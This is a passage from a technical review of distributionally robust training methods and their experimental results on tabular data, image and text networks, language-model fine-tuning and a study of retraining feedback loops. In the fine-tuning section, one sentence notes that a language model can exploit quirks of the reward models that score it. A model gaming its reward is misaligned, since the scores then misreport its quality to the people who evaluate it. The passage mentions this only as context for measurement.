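Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that the effects are not always strong. They suspect this is because typed digits differ from the worst case that the objective optimises for. Hard handwritten digits also have high losses, so part of the extra weight on high-loss examples goes to them.

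### Crime rates and dog breeds

Duchi and Namkoong used a regression on crime data to test the tail of the losses without reference to any group. The task was to predict violent crimes per head in 2,118 communities from 122 attributes. They split the data at random 50 times into 1,800 training and 318 test communities. They compared χ² training with lasso, ridge and elastic net, three common ways of limiting a linear model's coefficients.

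The robust models had similar or slightly higher median errors and much smaller maximum errors. As ρ rose from 0.001 to 10, the maximum kept falling while the median rose slowly. The other methods behaved quite differently as their limits on the coefficients changed, so the lower maximum doesn't seem to be a by-product of ordinary regularisation. However, the maximum is the error for one community, and lowering it need not lower the average error in any group that people care about.

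The named groups in the Stanford Dogs experiment are 120 breeds, each with 100 training photographs. The classifiers used older image features, computed without a neural network. Accuracy is the share of photographs whose true breed is among the top five guesses. On the hardest breed, it rose from 3% with ERM to 17% with robust training. Average accuracy also rose, from 28% to 38%, and accuracy varied less between breeds. On the breeds where ERM was least accurate, the gains grew as ρ increased to 10 and then shrank.

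Both figures improved, which is good for users but makes the experiment hard to interpret as a trade-off. Duchi and Namkoong suggest that a small amount of robustness acts as regularisation and reduces overfitting. Class imbalance may also explain some of the gain. They trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each breed, so only one example in 120 was a "yes". Rare positive examples tend to have high losses, and robust training gives them more weight. Simpler reweighting could also correct this imbalance.

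### Covariate-based and joint training on real data

The experiments so far on real data used only joint objectives. Duchi and colleagues compared joint and covariate-based training on three real tasks. The first uses the WS353 dataset, which has repeated outcomes because 13 people rated the similarity of each pair of words from 0 to 10. The model predicts the rating from numerical representations of the two words. It is quadratic in those representations but linear in its parameters, so training remains convex.

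All methods were trained on 1,989 individual ratings, and the robust methods used α₀ = 0.3. The test compared predictions with the average rating for each pair, which removes most of the disagreement between raters. Every method had a low average error. On the worst 5% of pairs, ERM did little better than random guessing. Joint training cut ERM's error on these pairs by nearly half, and covariate-based training cut it further. The dataset has only 353 pairs, so the worst 5% is at most 18 of them.

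In the second task, the models learned to predict quality scores from the chemical properties of 1,500 red wines and were tested only on white wines. The theory does not cover this shift, because white wines are not a subpopulation of red ones and their chemistry differs. Covariate-based training at α₀ = 0.15 nevertheless had lower losses than ERM and joint training, both on white wines as a whole and on their worst subpopulations of every size tested. The advantage held for smoothness constants from 0.1 to 300. The data had no repeated scores for the same wine, so Duchi and colleagues had to measure the joint worst case, which should have favoured joint training.

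Joint training fails most clearly on the third task, predicting reoffending from the COMPAS dataset. The models were linear classifiers with logistic loss and α₀ = 0.4. For each of seven recorded attributes, Duchi and colleagues divided the test set into people with and without the attribute and took the higher of the two error rates. The table gives averages over 100 random splits of the data. The ERM column shows the error rate in per cent, and the other columns show changes from it in percentage points.

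| Attribute | ERM | Joint, CVaR | Joint, second-moment | Covariate-based, L = 0.01 | Covariate-based, L = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 37.7 | +5.8 | +10.0 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| Young | 44.6 | +1.2 | +4.0 | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| Black | 37.7 | +5.2 | +9.7 | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| Hispanic | 37.5 | +7.4 | +9.6 | −1.7 | −2.1 |
| Other race | 37.9 | +6.6 | +10.9 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Female | 37.5 | +5.9 | +9.2 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
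| Misdemeanour | 37.6 | +5.1 | +9.0 | −1.5 | −1.8 |

Joint training raised the worst-group error on every split, by 1.2 to 10.9 points. ERM's error rate of more than a third probably explains much of this. With logistic loss, every mistake has a higher loss than every correct prediction, so the 40% of cases with the highest loss consist almost entirely of ERM's mistakes, many of which no model could avoid with these inputs. The second-moment version used a coefficient that covers groups down to 16%, so it concentrated on an even smaller set of confident mistakes, and it did worse still.

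Covariate-based training with the smaller constant lowered the error on six of the seven splits by 1.1 to 2.6 points, with margins of error of about one point. It did not help on the split between young people and everyone else, which already had the highest error. The paper's text reports a largest reduction of 3 points, for young versus old, but its results table shows no reduction of that size for either age attribute. With the larger constant, L = 0.01, the gains on those six splits were smaller and the increase in error for young people was larger.

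Robust linear classifiers had a higher average error than ERM in all 12 comparisons by Hu and colleagues. Together with the COMPAS result, this is a strong reason to avoid joint training for noisy classification. It does not apply to the digits, where labels are nearly always correct and a high loss usually means that the model could do better.

### Stronger baselines for tabular data

The recidivism, wine and crime datasets are all tabular, and the experiments compare robust linear models only with other linear models. Many developers would use an ensemble of decision trees for such data. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* compares a broader set of methods, including tree ensembles, logistic regression and robust methods such as CVaR, χ² and covariate-based training.

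*Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (2022) paired every robust method with a neural network because the robust losses require a model whose parameters can change continuously. Existing training procedures for trees are incompatible with these losses, so a developer who wants robust training may have to give up the model that works best on tabular data.

The results in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) suggest how much this choice can matter. The table gives average scores over five tabular datasets, and higher scores are better. XGBoost is a widely used tree ensemble.

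| Method | Mean score | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with ERM | 72.1 | 44.7 |
| XGBoost | 72.9 | 46.0 |
| CVaR | 69.1 | 45.6 |
| χ² | 70.0 | 47.8 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 69.0 | 43.2 |

Compared with the ERM network, CVaR raised the worst-group score by about one point and lowered the average score by three. The χ² objective had a better trade-off, raising the worst-group score by three points and lowering the average score by about two. XGBoost beat CVaR on both measures without any robust objective. These figures are averages across datasets, and individual results varied widely. On a credit default dataset, CVaR raised the worst-group score from 28.5 to 34.6, but on a bank customer dataset it lowered the score from 42.0 to 38.7.

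### Larger datasets

Levy and colleagues repeated the digit experiment with 600 typed images added to the 60,000 handwritten ones, then ran an experiment on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. In both, they trained a linear classifier on features from a network already trained in the ordinary way. For the hardest groups, they report accuracy and logarithmic loss, which also penalises misplaced confidence.

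On digits, the hardest group was usually the typed nines. Robust training lowered the worst group's loss by between 17.5% and 27%, depending on the objective, but raised its accuracy only slightly. Average accuracy did not visibly change, and average loss rose slightly. On ImageNet, robust training lowered the loss on the ten hardest classes by 5.6% to 9% and raised accuracy on them by roughly 4 points. Average performance worsened more noticeably than on digits, with loss rising by up to 10% and accuracy falling by about 1 point.

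Robust training affected the loss more than the accuracy, which fits the theorem that a robust objective based only on mistakes ranks classifiers by their ordinary error rate. The logarithmic loss is close to a count of mistakes when a model can classify nearly everything correctly, as on the digits. Robust training is therefore more useful to someone who relies on the predicted probabilities than to someone who uses only the top guess.

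The settings in these experiments don't match the sizes of the groups. For digits, CVaR used α₀ = 0.02, although typed nines make up only about 0.1% of the training data. For ImageNet it used α₀ = 0.1, although ten classes make up about 1%. The χ² radius was ρ = 1 in both, which formally protects only groups that make up at least a third of the data. Levy and colleagues chose these values from a grid, using validation data with group labels to find a good balance between average and worst-group results. Training needed no group labels, but the gains don't show what a modeller could achieve without any.

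The saving in computation doesn't depend on that choice. The next table gives the number of passes over the training data each method needed to get within 2% of the best objective value found, using the fastest mini-batch size for each objective.

| Objective | Digits, mini-batch | Digits, full batch | ImageNet, mini-batch | ImageNet, full batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 115 | 1,035 | 9 | 245 |
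| χ² constraint | 60 | 570 | 5 | 160 |
| χ² penalty | 104 | 1,680 | 5 | 180 |

Mini-batches reduced the work by a factor of 9 to 16 on digits and 27 to 36 on ImageNet. For the χ² penalty on ImageNet, batches of 5,000 took 16.5 minutes on four processors, compared with more than six hours for the full-batch method. Very small batches were less efficient because they used the hardware poorly. With the χ² constraint on digits, even batches of 50 never came within 2% of the best value.

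Levy and colleagues found that updating the threshold and the model together was competitive with mini-batches on digits at α₀ = 0.02, but fell increasingly behind as they lowered α₀ towards 0.0002. This matches the theoretical counts, which are 1/α₀² for joint updates and 1/α₀ for mini-batches. Software is now less of an obstacle. *DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source Python library that offers 14 robust formulations for regression and classification and works with scikit-learn and PyTorch.

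Levy and colleagues confirmed in both experiments that small batches underestimated the robust objective by a wide margin. Yet training on small batches usually produced models close to the best for the true objective, a better result than the theory could explain. They suggest that the underestimate may be nearly the same for every model, in which case it changes the reported value without changing which model is best.

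## Experiments with neural networks and language models

A large neural network can fit nearly every training example, including those in small groups. When it does, its failures on a small group show up only on new data. Unlike a linear model, such a network doesn't have to trade one group's training loss against another's, so the weights that distributionally robust optimisation puts on training examples may have little effect on the final model.

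For nonnegative losses, CVaR at level α₀ is at most the average loss divided by α₀. If a network's average training loss is 0.0001, its training CVaR at α₀ = 0.01 is at most 0.01. ERM has then nearly solved the robust problem on the training data, and W(θ) on those data cannot be used to detect a group that the network has memorised without learning to classify.

### Zero training loss and regularisation

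Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated the problem with group DRO, which has the advantage of using group labels. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT, a language network, on MultiNLI. The task in MultiNLI is to classify whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" occur mostly in contradictions, so a network can learn to rely on them. The smallest group, pairs whose second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first, makes up 0.7% of the training data.

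They then made it harder for the networks to fit the training data, either by applying an unusually strong penalty on large parameters (an ℓ2 penalty) or by stopping training early. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Setting | Dataset | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
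| Standard | CelebA | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

In the standard setting, both methods reached at least 99% training accuracy in every group. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO did not help there. This is right for CelebA and nearly right for MultiNLI, but their results show a gain of 17 points on Waterbirds.

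With the strong penalty, the Waterbirds network trained with ERM could no longer memorise the exceptions, and its training accuracy on the worst group fell to 35.7%. Group DRO kept that accuracy at 97.5% under the same penalty, and most of the advantage carried over to new photographs. The robust objective matters again when the network can't fit every training example, because the objective then affects which groups it fits well.

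Small groups still lost more accuracy between training and testing than large ones, so Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to the loss of each group, where n_g is its number of training examples. At C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the group of 56 waterbirds on land, and would add 0.03 to the loss of a group of 3,500. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. The adjustment has no equivalent in CVaR, because CVaR's worst subpopulation always has about α₀n examples and the same term would be a constant.

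Giving every known group equal weight did almost as well as group DRO on the two image tasks, with worst-group accuracies of 88.0% and 83.3%, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4%. For non-convex losses, there may be no fixed weights that produce the robust solution. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points in which the best worst-case loss is 0.6, but every choice of weights gives a model with a worst-case loss of 1.

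### When reweighting ends at the ERM model

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the argument to every method that trains on a weighted average of losses, even if the weights change at each step. These methods include CVaR, χ² training and group DRO.

The simplest case is a linear model with more parameters than examples, trained with squared error. Each gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and the example weights affect only the proportions in that combination. Suppose one example has input (1, 0, 0) and outcome 1, another has input (0, 1, 1) and outcome 2, and all three parameters start at zero. Every step changes the second and third parameters by the same amount, so both must equal 1 in a perfect fit. Training therefore ends at (1, 1, 1) whichever example gets more weight,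 although (1, 2, 0) would fit the data equally well.

The general results need different conditions, and not all of them apply to CVaR, which gives zero weight to every example below its threshold.

| Setting | Main conditions | Result | Applies to CVaR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, squared error | Linearly independent inputs; training loss goes to zero | Same final model as ERM | Yes, if training CVaR goes to zero |
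| Very wide network, squared error | Every weight settles at a positive value | Predictions approach ERM's as width grows | Not in general |
| The same, with an ℓ2 penalty | Training loss falls below ε | Outputs within order √ε of unpenalised ERM, for a wide enough network | Yes |
| Linear classifier, logistic loss | Weights stay away from zero; training loss goes to zero; direction of the parameters converges | The classifier with the largest margin, as for ERM | Not in general |

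The results for wide networks also assume fully connected layers, a small learning rate and very long training. Networks this wide behave almost like linear models, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not transfer to ordinary networks. Their theorem on penalties is consistent with the earlier experiments, because it rules out a large difference from ERM only if the training loss stays small. But the penalty can reduce training accuracy only slightly. The penalised group DRO network on Waterbirds still classified 99.1% of its training photographs correctly.

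Zhai and colleagues conclude that reweighting cannot by itself produce robust performance on new data. The group DRO results show that this conclusion is too strong for networks whose training is stopped early. Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping helps on some easy tasks, but cite benchmarks of real applications where it brought no significant gain. They suggest alternatives including more data, a better pretrained starting point and losses that enforce a larger margin for small groups.

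### CVaR on benchmarks with hidden groups

The comparison in Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, covers four datasets whose smallest groups each make up about 1% of the training data. Their own method, JTT, has two stages:

1. Train an ERM model briefly and record the training examples that it misclassifies.
2. Train a new model with extra copies of those examples.

The first stage is brief because a fully trained network would make no mistakes to record. On Waterbirds, the first stage lasted 60 passes over the data, and each recorded example then appeared 100 times. On CelebA, it lasted one pass, with 50 copies of each recorded example.

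The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in per cent. Only group DRO used group labels for the training data, but the team chose every method's settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on the validation data, which requires group labels.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 / 72.6 | 96.0 / 75.9 | 93.3 / 86.7 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
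| CelebA | 95.6 / 47.2 | 82.5 / 64.4 | 88.0 / 81.1 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.4 / 67.9 | 82.0 / 68.0 | 78.6 / 72.6 | 81.4 / 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 92.6 / 57.4 | 92.5 / 60.5 | 91.1 / 69.3 | 88.9 / 69.9 |

CVaR raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points on CelebA but lowered average accuracy by 13 points. On the other three datasets, it raised worst-group accuracy by 0.1 to 3.3 points. Averaged over the four datasets, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, while CVaR closed about 21% by the same calculation.

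The chosen values of α₀ were 0.2 on Waterbirds, 0.00852 on CelebA and 0.5 on both text datasets. Only the CelebA value was small enough to cover the smallest group. It was also awkward to train with because a batch of 128 images leaves a tail of about one image, which may partly explain the drop in average accuracy.

Liu and colleagues also examined which examples got the extra weight. On Waterbirds, JTT's list contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, and they made up 19% of the list. They made up between 1% and 10% of CVaR's tail during training, and at times the tail contained as few as a fifth of them. On CelebA, blond men made up a slightly larger share of CVaR's tail than of JTT's list, but the tail was so small that it contained only 13% of them.

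The changing tail seems to be a large part of CVaR's difficulty. Updating JTT's list every 10 passes over Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when updating it every 50. The particular photographs on the list mattered little, since replacing each one with a random photograph from the same group left accuracy at 86%.

Neither method worked without group labels for tuning. When settings were chosen for average validation accuracy, CVaR had a worst-group accuracy of 62.0% on Waterbirds and 36.1% on CelebA, and JTT had 62.5% and 40.6%. These figures are close to those of an ordinary ERM network in the earlier experiments. However, tuning can work with few labels. With a tenth of the usual Waterbirds validation set, or 119 photographs, JTT still reached 86.9%, although halving that set lowered the result to 76.0%.

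### Inferring groups and allowing for shifts within them

Most of the progress on these benchmarks since 2021 has come from inferring the hidden groups before robust training, with little further use of CVaR. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) lists several such methods. One of them, SSA, infers the groups from a limited validation set and then runs group DRO. Its worst-group accuracy is 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA, against 90.6% and 89.3% for group DRO with the true training labels. JTT has 83.8% and 81.5% in the same comparison.

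Jo and colleagues address a different weakness of Group DRO, which treats each group's training examples as representative, although a few dozen photographs may not be. Their set of distributions allows the groups' proportions to change and each group's examples to move a short distance, measured in the network's last layer before the output. The permitted distance shrinks as 1/√n_g, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group, so examples in smaller groups can move further. In each step, the algorithm shifts an example's features in the direction that raises its loss, increases the weight of groups with high losses and then updates the network.

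One experiment modified CelebA so that the blond men in the training set wore no glasses and those in the test set did. The hierarchical method raised worst-group accuracy from group DRO's 59.8% to 72.1%, while average accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.3%. The strongest competitor on the ordinary CelebA split dropped from 91.0% worst-group accuracy on that split to 56.3% on the modified one. On the unmodified datasets, the hierarchical method's gain over group DRO was about one percentage point or less.

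The method needs group labels for training. Its general formula can limit how far group proportions move, which would set a minimum size for a protected mixture of groups. The experiments remove that limit, so the method protects each listed group whatever its share, as group DRO does, but gives no guarantee for unlisted groups.

### Choosing weights by gradient

In *Alpha and Prejudice*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) keep the minimum share and use no group labels in training, but they compute the weights differently. They argue that a high loss is a poor guide to an example's usefulness, because the example's gradient can still be zero. Their method, intrinsic reweighting, takes the α₀ share of examples with the highest losses and averages their gradients. It then weights every example in proportion to the inner product of its own gradient with this average, or gives it zero weight if the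 product is negative. An example outside the high-loss share can therefore get weight if learning from it would lower the losses within that share.

In these experiments, α₀ was the true share of the smallest of four groups. The groups were defined by gender and race, except on CelebA, where they were defined by gender and whether the person was young. The CelebA task was to predict hair colour, but the results are not comparable with those above because the groups differ. The table shows average and worst-group accuracy. Blind Pareto Fairness gives higher weights to high-loss examples but keeps a minimum weight for the rest. The method in the last row uses group labels in training.

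| Method | Adult income, α₀ = 0.048 | Law School, α₀ = 0.027 | COMPAS, α₀ = 0.095 | CelebA, α₀ = 0.072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ² | 76.3 / 69.7 | 79.9 / 56.1 | 54.9 / 47.7 | 52.2 / 45.9 |
| CVaR | 75.1 / 69.9 | 75.0 / 57.1 | 53.4 / 48.8 | 69.0 / 64.8 |
| Blind Pareto Fairness | 82.1 / 76.9 | 87.0 / 75.9 | 59.9 / 56.4 | 92.9 / 90.3 |
| Intrinsic reweighting | 84.4 / 79.8 | 87.2 / 77.4 | 66.3 / 64.6 | 92.4 / 91.1 |
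| Known groups | 85.3 / 81.2 | 88.3 / 78.7 | 66.4 / 63.9 | 92.9 / 91.6 |

The gains over CVaR are large on both measures, and intrinsic reweighting comes close to the method with labels. Discarding most of the data at every step seems to hurt CVaR seriously, since keeping a minimum weight recovers much of the lost performance. But the comparison leaves out ERM, so it does not show how much of the improvement comes from robustness and how much from undoing the damage done by CVaR. The χ² baseline also uses the radius (1/α₀ − 1)², which on CelebA protects groups down to 0.6% of the data, a far more demanding target than 7.2%.

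Li and colleagues suggest a way to estimate α₀ without learning which group anyone belongs to. Each participant is asked whether they belong to the group, flips a coin, and answers truthfully on tails. On heads, a second flip decides the answer. If a share α of participants belong to the group, the expected share of "yes" answers is β = ¼(1 − α) + ¾α, so α = 2β − ½. If 30% of 10,000 participants answer "yes", the estimate is 10%, with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points.

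### Language models: a tail of topics

Even very large language models may need robust weights. Many different words can follow a given passage, so a model cannot reduce its loss on new text to zero, and probability it assigns to one kind of text is unavailable for another.

*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) measured how adding news text to the training data changes a model's perplexity on Yelp restaurant reviews. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. A model trained on 500,000 review sentences had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. Adding 4.5 million news sentences, so that reviews made up 10% of the data, raised it to 43.

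Applying ordinary CVaR to sentences made perplexity much worse. At α₀ = 0.2, it exceeded 80 for every mixture of the two sources, because the hardest fifth of sentences can consist of garbled text that resembles no realistic use. Oren and colleagues therefore apply CVaR to topics instead. An automatic method sorts the sentences into ten topics by vocabulary, and a topic's weight can rise to at most 1/α₀ times its share of the data. For example, if three topics with shares of 10%, 20% and 70% have losses of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, then at α₀ = 0.2 the smallest topic's weight can rise to one half, the middle one gets the other half, and the objective is 0.5. Sentences within a topic keep their relative weights, so garbled ones cannot dominate.

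The losses also need a correction, because some topics are harder to predict than others. If the best possible loss is 5 on news and 3 on reviews, a model with losses of 5.1 and 4 can improve far more on reviews, even though its loss is higher on news. Oren and colleagues subtract an estimate of each topic's best possible loss, which they get from a simple model that predicts each word from the previous one. Without this correction, training concentrated almost entirely on news.

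With both changes, perplexity on reviews fell by 5.5 points in the 10% mixture, reversing about half of the increase caused by the news text. It fell by 4 points on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, which were not in the training data. When all the training text came from Yelp and the protection was unnecessary, setting α₀ = 0.2 raised perplexity by about 2 points.

Because small values of α₀ made training unstable, the procedure departed from pure CVaR. The team never set α₀ below 0.2, even for the 10% mixture, and kept every topic's weight at no less than a tenth of its normal value. Sagawa and colleagues later found the original algorithm unstable in some settings and replaced its abrupt switches between groups with gradual changes in weight.

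### CVaR over a model's own responses

Recent work has mostly moved from the training text to fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's choices between responses, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the average reward with CVaR at a fixed α₀, so training concentrates on the worst responses.

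*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model that takes α₀ as an input, so a user can change α₀ without retraining. A small additional network predicts the threshold η for each prompt and each α₀. The main experiments use Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, which is far smaller than the models behind current chatbots.

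The comparison with fixed levels shows the drawback of a small α₀. The table gives the mean score over the worst 20% and worst 80% of responses for models trained with the older method at α₀ = 0.1 and α₀ = 0.9. Higher scores are better, and the mean over the worst 80% is the closest available figure to an ordinary average.

| Task | α₀ = 0.1, worst 20% | α₀ = 0.1, worst 80% | α₀ = 0.9, worst 20% | α₀ = 0.9, worst 80% |
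|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful answers | 8.48 | 9.14 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Positive film reviews | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding toxic text | −0.105 | −0.086 | −0.292 | −0.094 |

Training at α₀ = 0.1 greatly improved the worst responses on all three tasks. It lowered the broader average only for film reviews, and that drop of 0.10 was smaller than the standard deviation between runs (about 0.25). On the two safety tasks, the broader average was slightly better than with α₀ = 0.9. The single adjustable model came close to the best fixed-level model in each case. For example, on harmful answers it scored 8.54 at a test level of 0.2 and 9.19 at 0.8, though it had seen neither level in training.

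The scores come from automatic classifiers and reward models, and a language model can learn to exploit their quirks. The team therefore also had a separate language model compare the responses, and the results broadly agreed with the scores.

These objectives compute CVaR over the possible responses to each prompt and then average over prompts, so they protect against rare bad responses but give no guarantee for a small group of users. Suppose every response to 90% of prompts has a reward of 1, and every response to the other 10% has a reward of 0. The objective is 0.9 at every α₀, the same as the average reward, while CVaR over prompts at α₀ = 0.1 would be 0.

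### Preference data and reasoning problems

Methods for preference learning consider shifts across users and prompts, but few use a minimum subpopulation share. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) builds on direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. It minimises the worst expected loss over a Wasserstein or Kullback–Leibler ball around the preference data. The Kullback–Leibler version can protect unlabelled groups if the ball is large enough. A radius of log(1/α₀) covers every subpopulation with a share of at least α₀, so covering a 5% group takes a radius of about 3.0. *TPO* (2026) combines shifts between groups of users with shifts in prompts and preferences inside each group, much as the hierarchical method does for images.

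In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the groups can be levels of difficulty. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) builds on GRPO, a common method that samples several attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above the problem's average. Its method sorts problems into bins by how often the model has recently solved them within eight attempts, then raises the weight of bins with a high average loss, using a version of the group DRO algorithm by Soma and colleagues. Nobody labels the problems, and the bins change as the model improves. The method sets no minimum subpopulation probability α₀, so a bin's weight can rise however few problems it contains.

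One study trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on about 14,000 reasoning problems. Adjusting the problem weights raised the share of test problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 9.7%, 13.1% and 9.0% relative to GRPO. A separate version kept the weights fixed and gave harder problems more attempts, with the same number of attempts overall. Its gains were 10.6%, 10.6% and 9.2%.

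These gains are in average performance, so robust weighting here seems to have made better use of training time rather than improving a minority's results by worsening the majority's. But the measure counts a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds, so a model could improve on it without becoming more reliable on a single attempt. The hardest problems may also gain little from extra weight, because when every attempt at a problem fails, each scores exactly the average and GRPO provides no learning signal.

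## A study with people: autocomplete and repeated retraining

The experiments described so far used fixed training data, but companies often retrain deployed systems on data from their current users, so a system's errors can affect who appears in the next dataset. If some speakers of a dialect stop using a speech recogniser because it works poorly for them, the next version is trained on less data from that dialect and may work even worse for its remaining speakers. Hashimoto and colleagues call this "disparity amplification". They modelled it mathematically, simulated it, and ran a study with 1,000 people using autocomplete systems.

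In their model, group k has λ_k users in the current round. A fraction ν(R_k) of them stay, where R_k is the group's average loss and ν is a function that falls as the loss rises. Then b_k new users arrive:

next λ_k = λ_k·ν(R_k) + b_k.

The group's share of the next training set is its new λ_k divided by the total over all groups.

Suppose the 90/10 mixture starts with 900 and 100 users, each group gains 50 new users per round, and the retention rate is ν(R) = exp(−R). With ERM's guess of −0.8, 96% of the majority and 4% of the minority stay. After the new users arrive, the groups have about 915 and 54 users, so the minority's share falls from 10% to 5.6%. Retraining moves the guess to −0.89 and raises the minority's loss from 3.24 to 3.57.

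The robust guess of 0 gives everyone a loss of 1, so 37% of each group stay. The minority's share rises to 18.5%, but the total falls to 468 users, compared with 969 under ERM. In this example, robust training protects the minority's share largely because it causes more majority users to leave.

### Equal losses can be unstable

ERM can also turn a fair model into an unfair one. Suppose the groups at −1 and +1 are the same size and gain equal numbers of new users. ERM's guess is 0, both groups have a loss of 1, and the sizes can stay equal indefinitely. Now suppose one group happens to be larger than usual by a small fraction d and the other smaller by d. ERM's guess moves by d towards the larger group, whose loss falls to about 1 − 2d.

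The larger group now keeps more users than usual, by a fraction of about 3d. Of this, d comes from the group's larger size and 2d from a higher share of its members staying. Returning users normally make up e⁻¹, or 37%, of the group, so its lead in the next round is 3 × 0.37 × d ≈ 1.10d. The lead grows by about 10% per round at first and doubles in about seven rounds. Eventually the guess approaches the larger group's value.

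Hashimoto and colleagues derive a general test for K groups with equal sizes and losses. For strongly convex losses, the equal state is unstable if

largest eigenvalue of ∇L·H⁻¹·∇Lᵀ > K(1 − ν)/|ν′|.

Here ∇L contains the gradient of each group's loss, H is the second derivative of the average loss, and ν′ is the slope of the retention function. The left side measures how strongly group sizes affect the groups' losses, and the right side is lower when retention is more sensitive to loss. In the example, the gradients are 2 and −2, and H is 2, so the left side is (4 + 4)/2 = 4. The right side is 2(e − 1) ≈ 3.4, so the equal state is unstable.

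The equal state can be stable under some retention functions. If ν(R) = exp(−2R), only 14% of users stay, the right side rises to 6.4, and new arrivals restore the balance. But with the absolute loss |θ − Z|, ERM's estimate jumps to whichever group is larger, so no retention function can make the equal state stable.

Robust training at α₀ = 0.2 keeps the guess at 0 after a small change in group sizes. Both groups then retain the same fraction of users, and the lead shrinks from d to 0.37d. Hashimoto and colleagues found the same contrast with three groups centred on the corners of a triangle. ERM was stable only when one group dominated, whereas robust training was stable only when users were split equally among the groups.

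### A condition for keeping every group above α₀

A more general result does not require the groups to start out equal. Suppose that every group has a share above α₀ among both current and new users, and that no group keeps more than a fraction ν_max of its users. Suppose also that the total number of users is at most the number of new users per round divided by 1 − ν_max. A group's share then stays above α₀ in the next round if its retention is at least

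1 − (1 − ν_max)·s/α₀,

where s is its share of new users. With α₀ = 0.1, s = 0.2 and ν_max = 0.9, the group must keep at least 80% of its users. If s is barely above 0.1, it must keep nearly 90%, because new arrivals can no longer make up for poorer retention.

The second-moment objective bounds every protected group's loss. The condition therefore holds if the objective is below the loss at which retention would fall to the required level. The modeller can compute the objective without group labels, but not the required retention level, which depends on the retention function and the groups' shares of new users. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify in practice. Even the lowest achievable objective may be too high to satisfy the condition. The result also assumes constant arrivals, although a service with a bad reputation in one community would probably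 attract fewer new users there.

### Simulated retraining

The team simulated the loop with a classifier for two clusters of points. One boundary classified both clusters well, but the best boundary for either cluster alone was only 50% accurate on the other. Each cluster started with 1,000 users and gained 1,000 per round, and users left in proportion to their error rate. In each round, the team retrained a logistic regression, using either ERM or robust training with a threshold of η = 0.95, the best value for α₀ = 0.2. Log loss exceeds 0.95 only when the model assigns the correct label a probability below 39%, so correctly classified points did not affect robust training.

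ERM began with high accuracy on both clusters. Random differences then grew, and in most runs accuracy on the smaller cluster fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. The robust model's accuracy stayed at about 0.8. In a further test, its accuracy on the minority was 75% when that group made up only 1% of the data. This is better than the theory guarantees, since the printed coefficient at α₀ = 0.2 covers only groups that make up at least about 3% of the data.

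Under this retention rule, small differences in accuracy can produce large differences in group size. With 1,000 arrivals per round, a group's size settles at 1,000 divided by its error rate, which is 2,000 users at 50% error, 5,000 at 20% and 100,000 at 1%. The simulation is good evidence that robust training can stop this kind of feedback. It can't show how common such feedback is, because the team chose both the retention rule and two clusters with conflicting needs.

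### The autocomplete study

For the study with people, Hashimoto and colleagues used 366,361 tweets in two dialects, which they call African-American English and Standard-American English. African-American English made up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the training tweets. For each mixture, they trained one autocomplete system with ERM and one with the robust objective. All ten systems were bigram models, which predict each word from the one before it.

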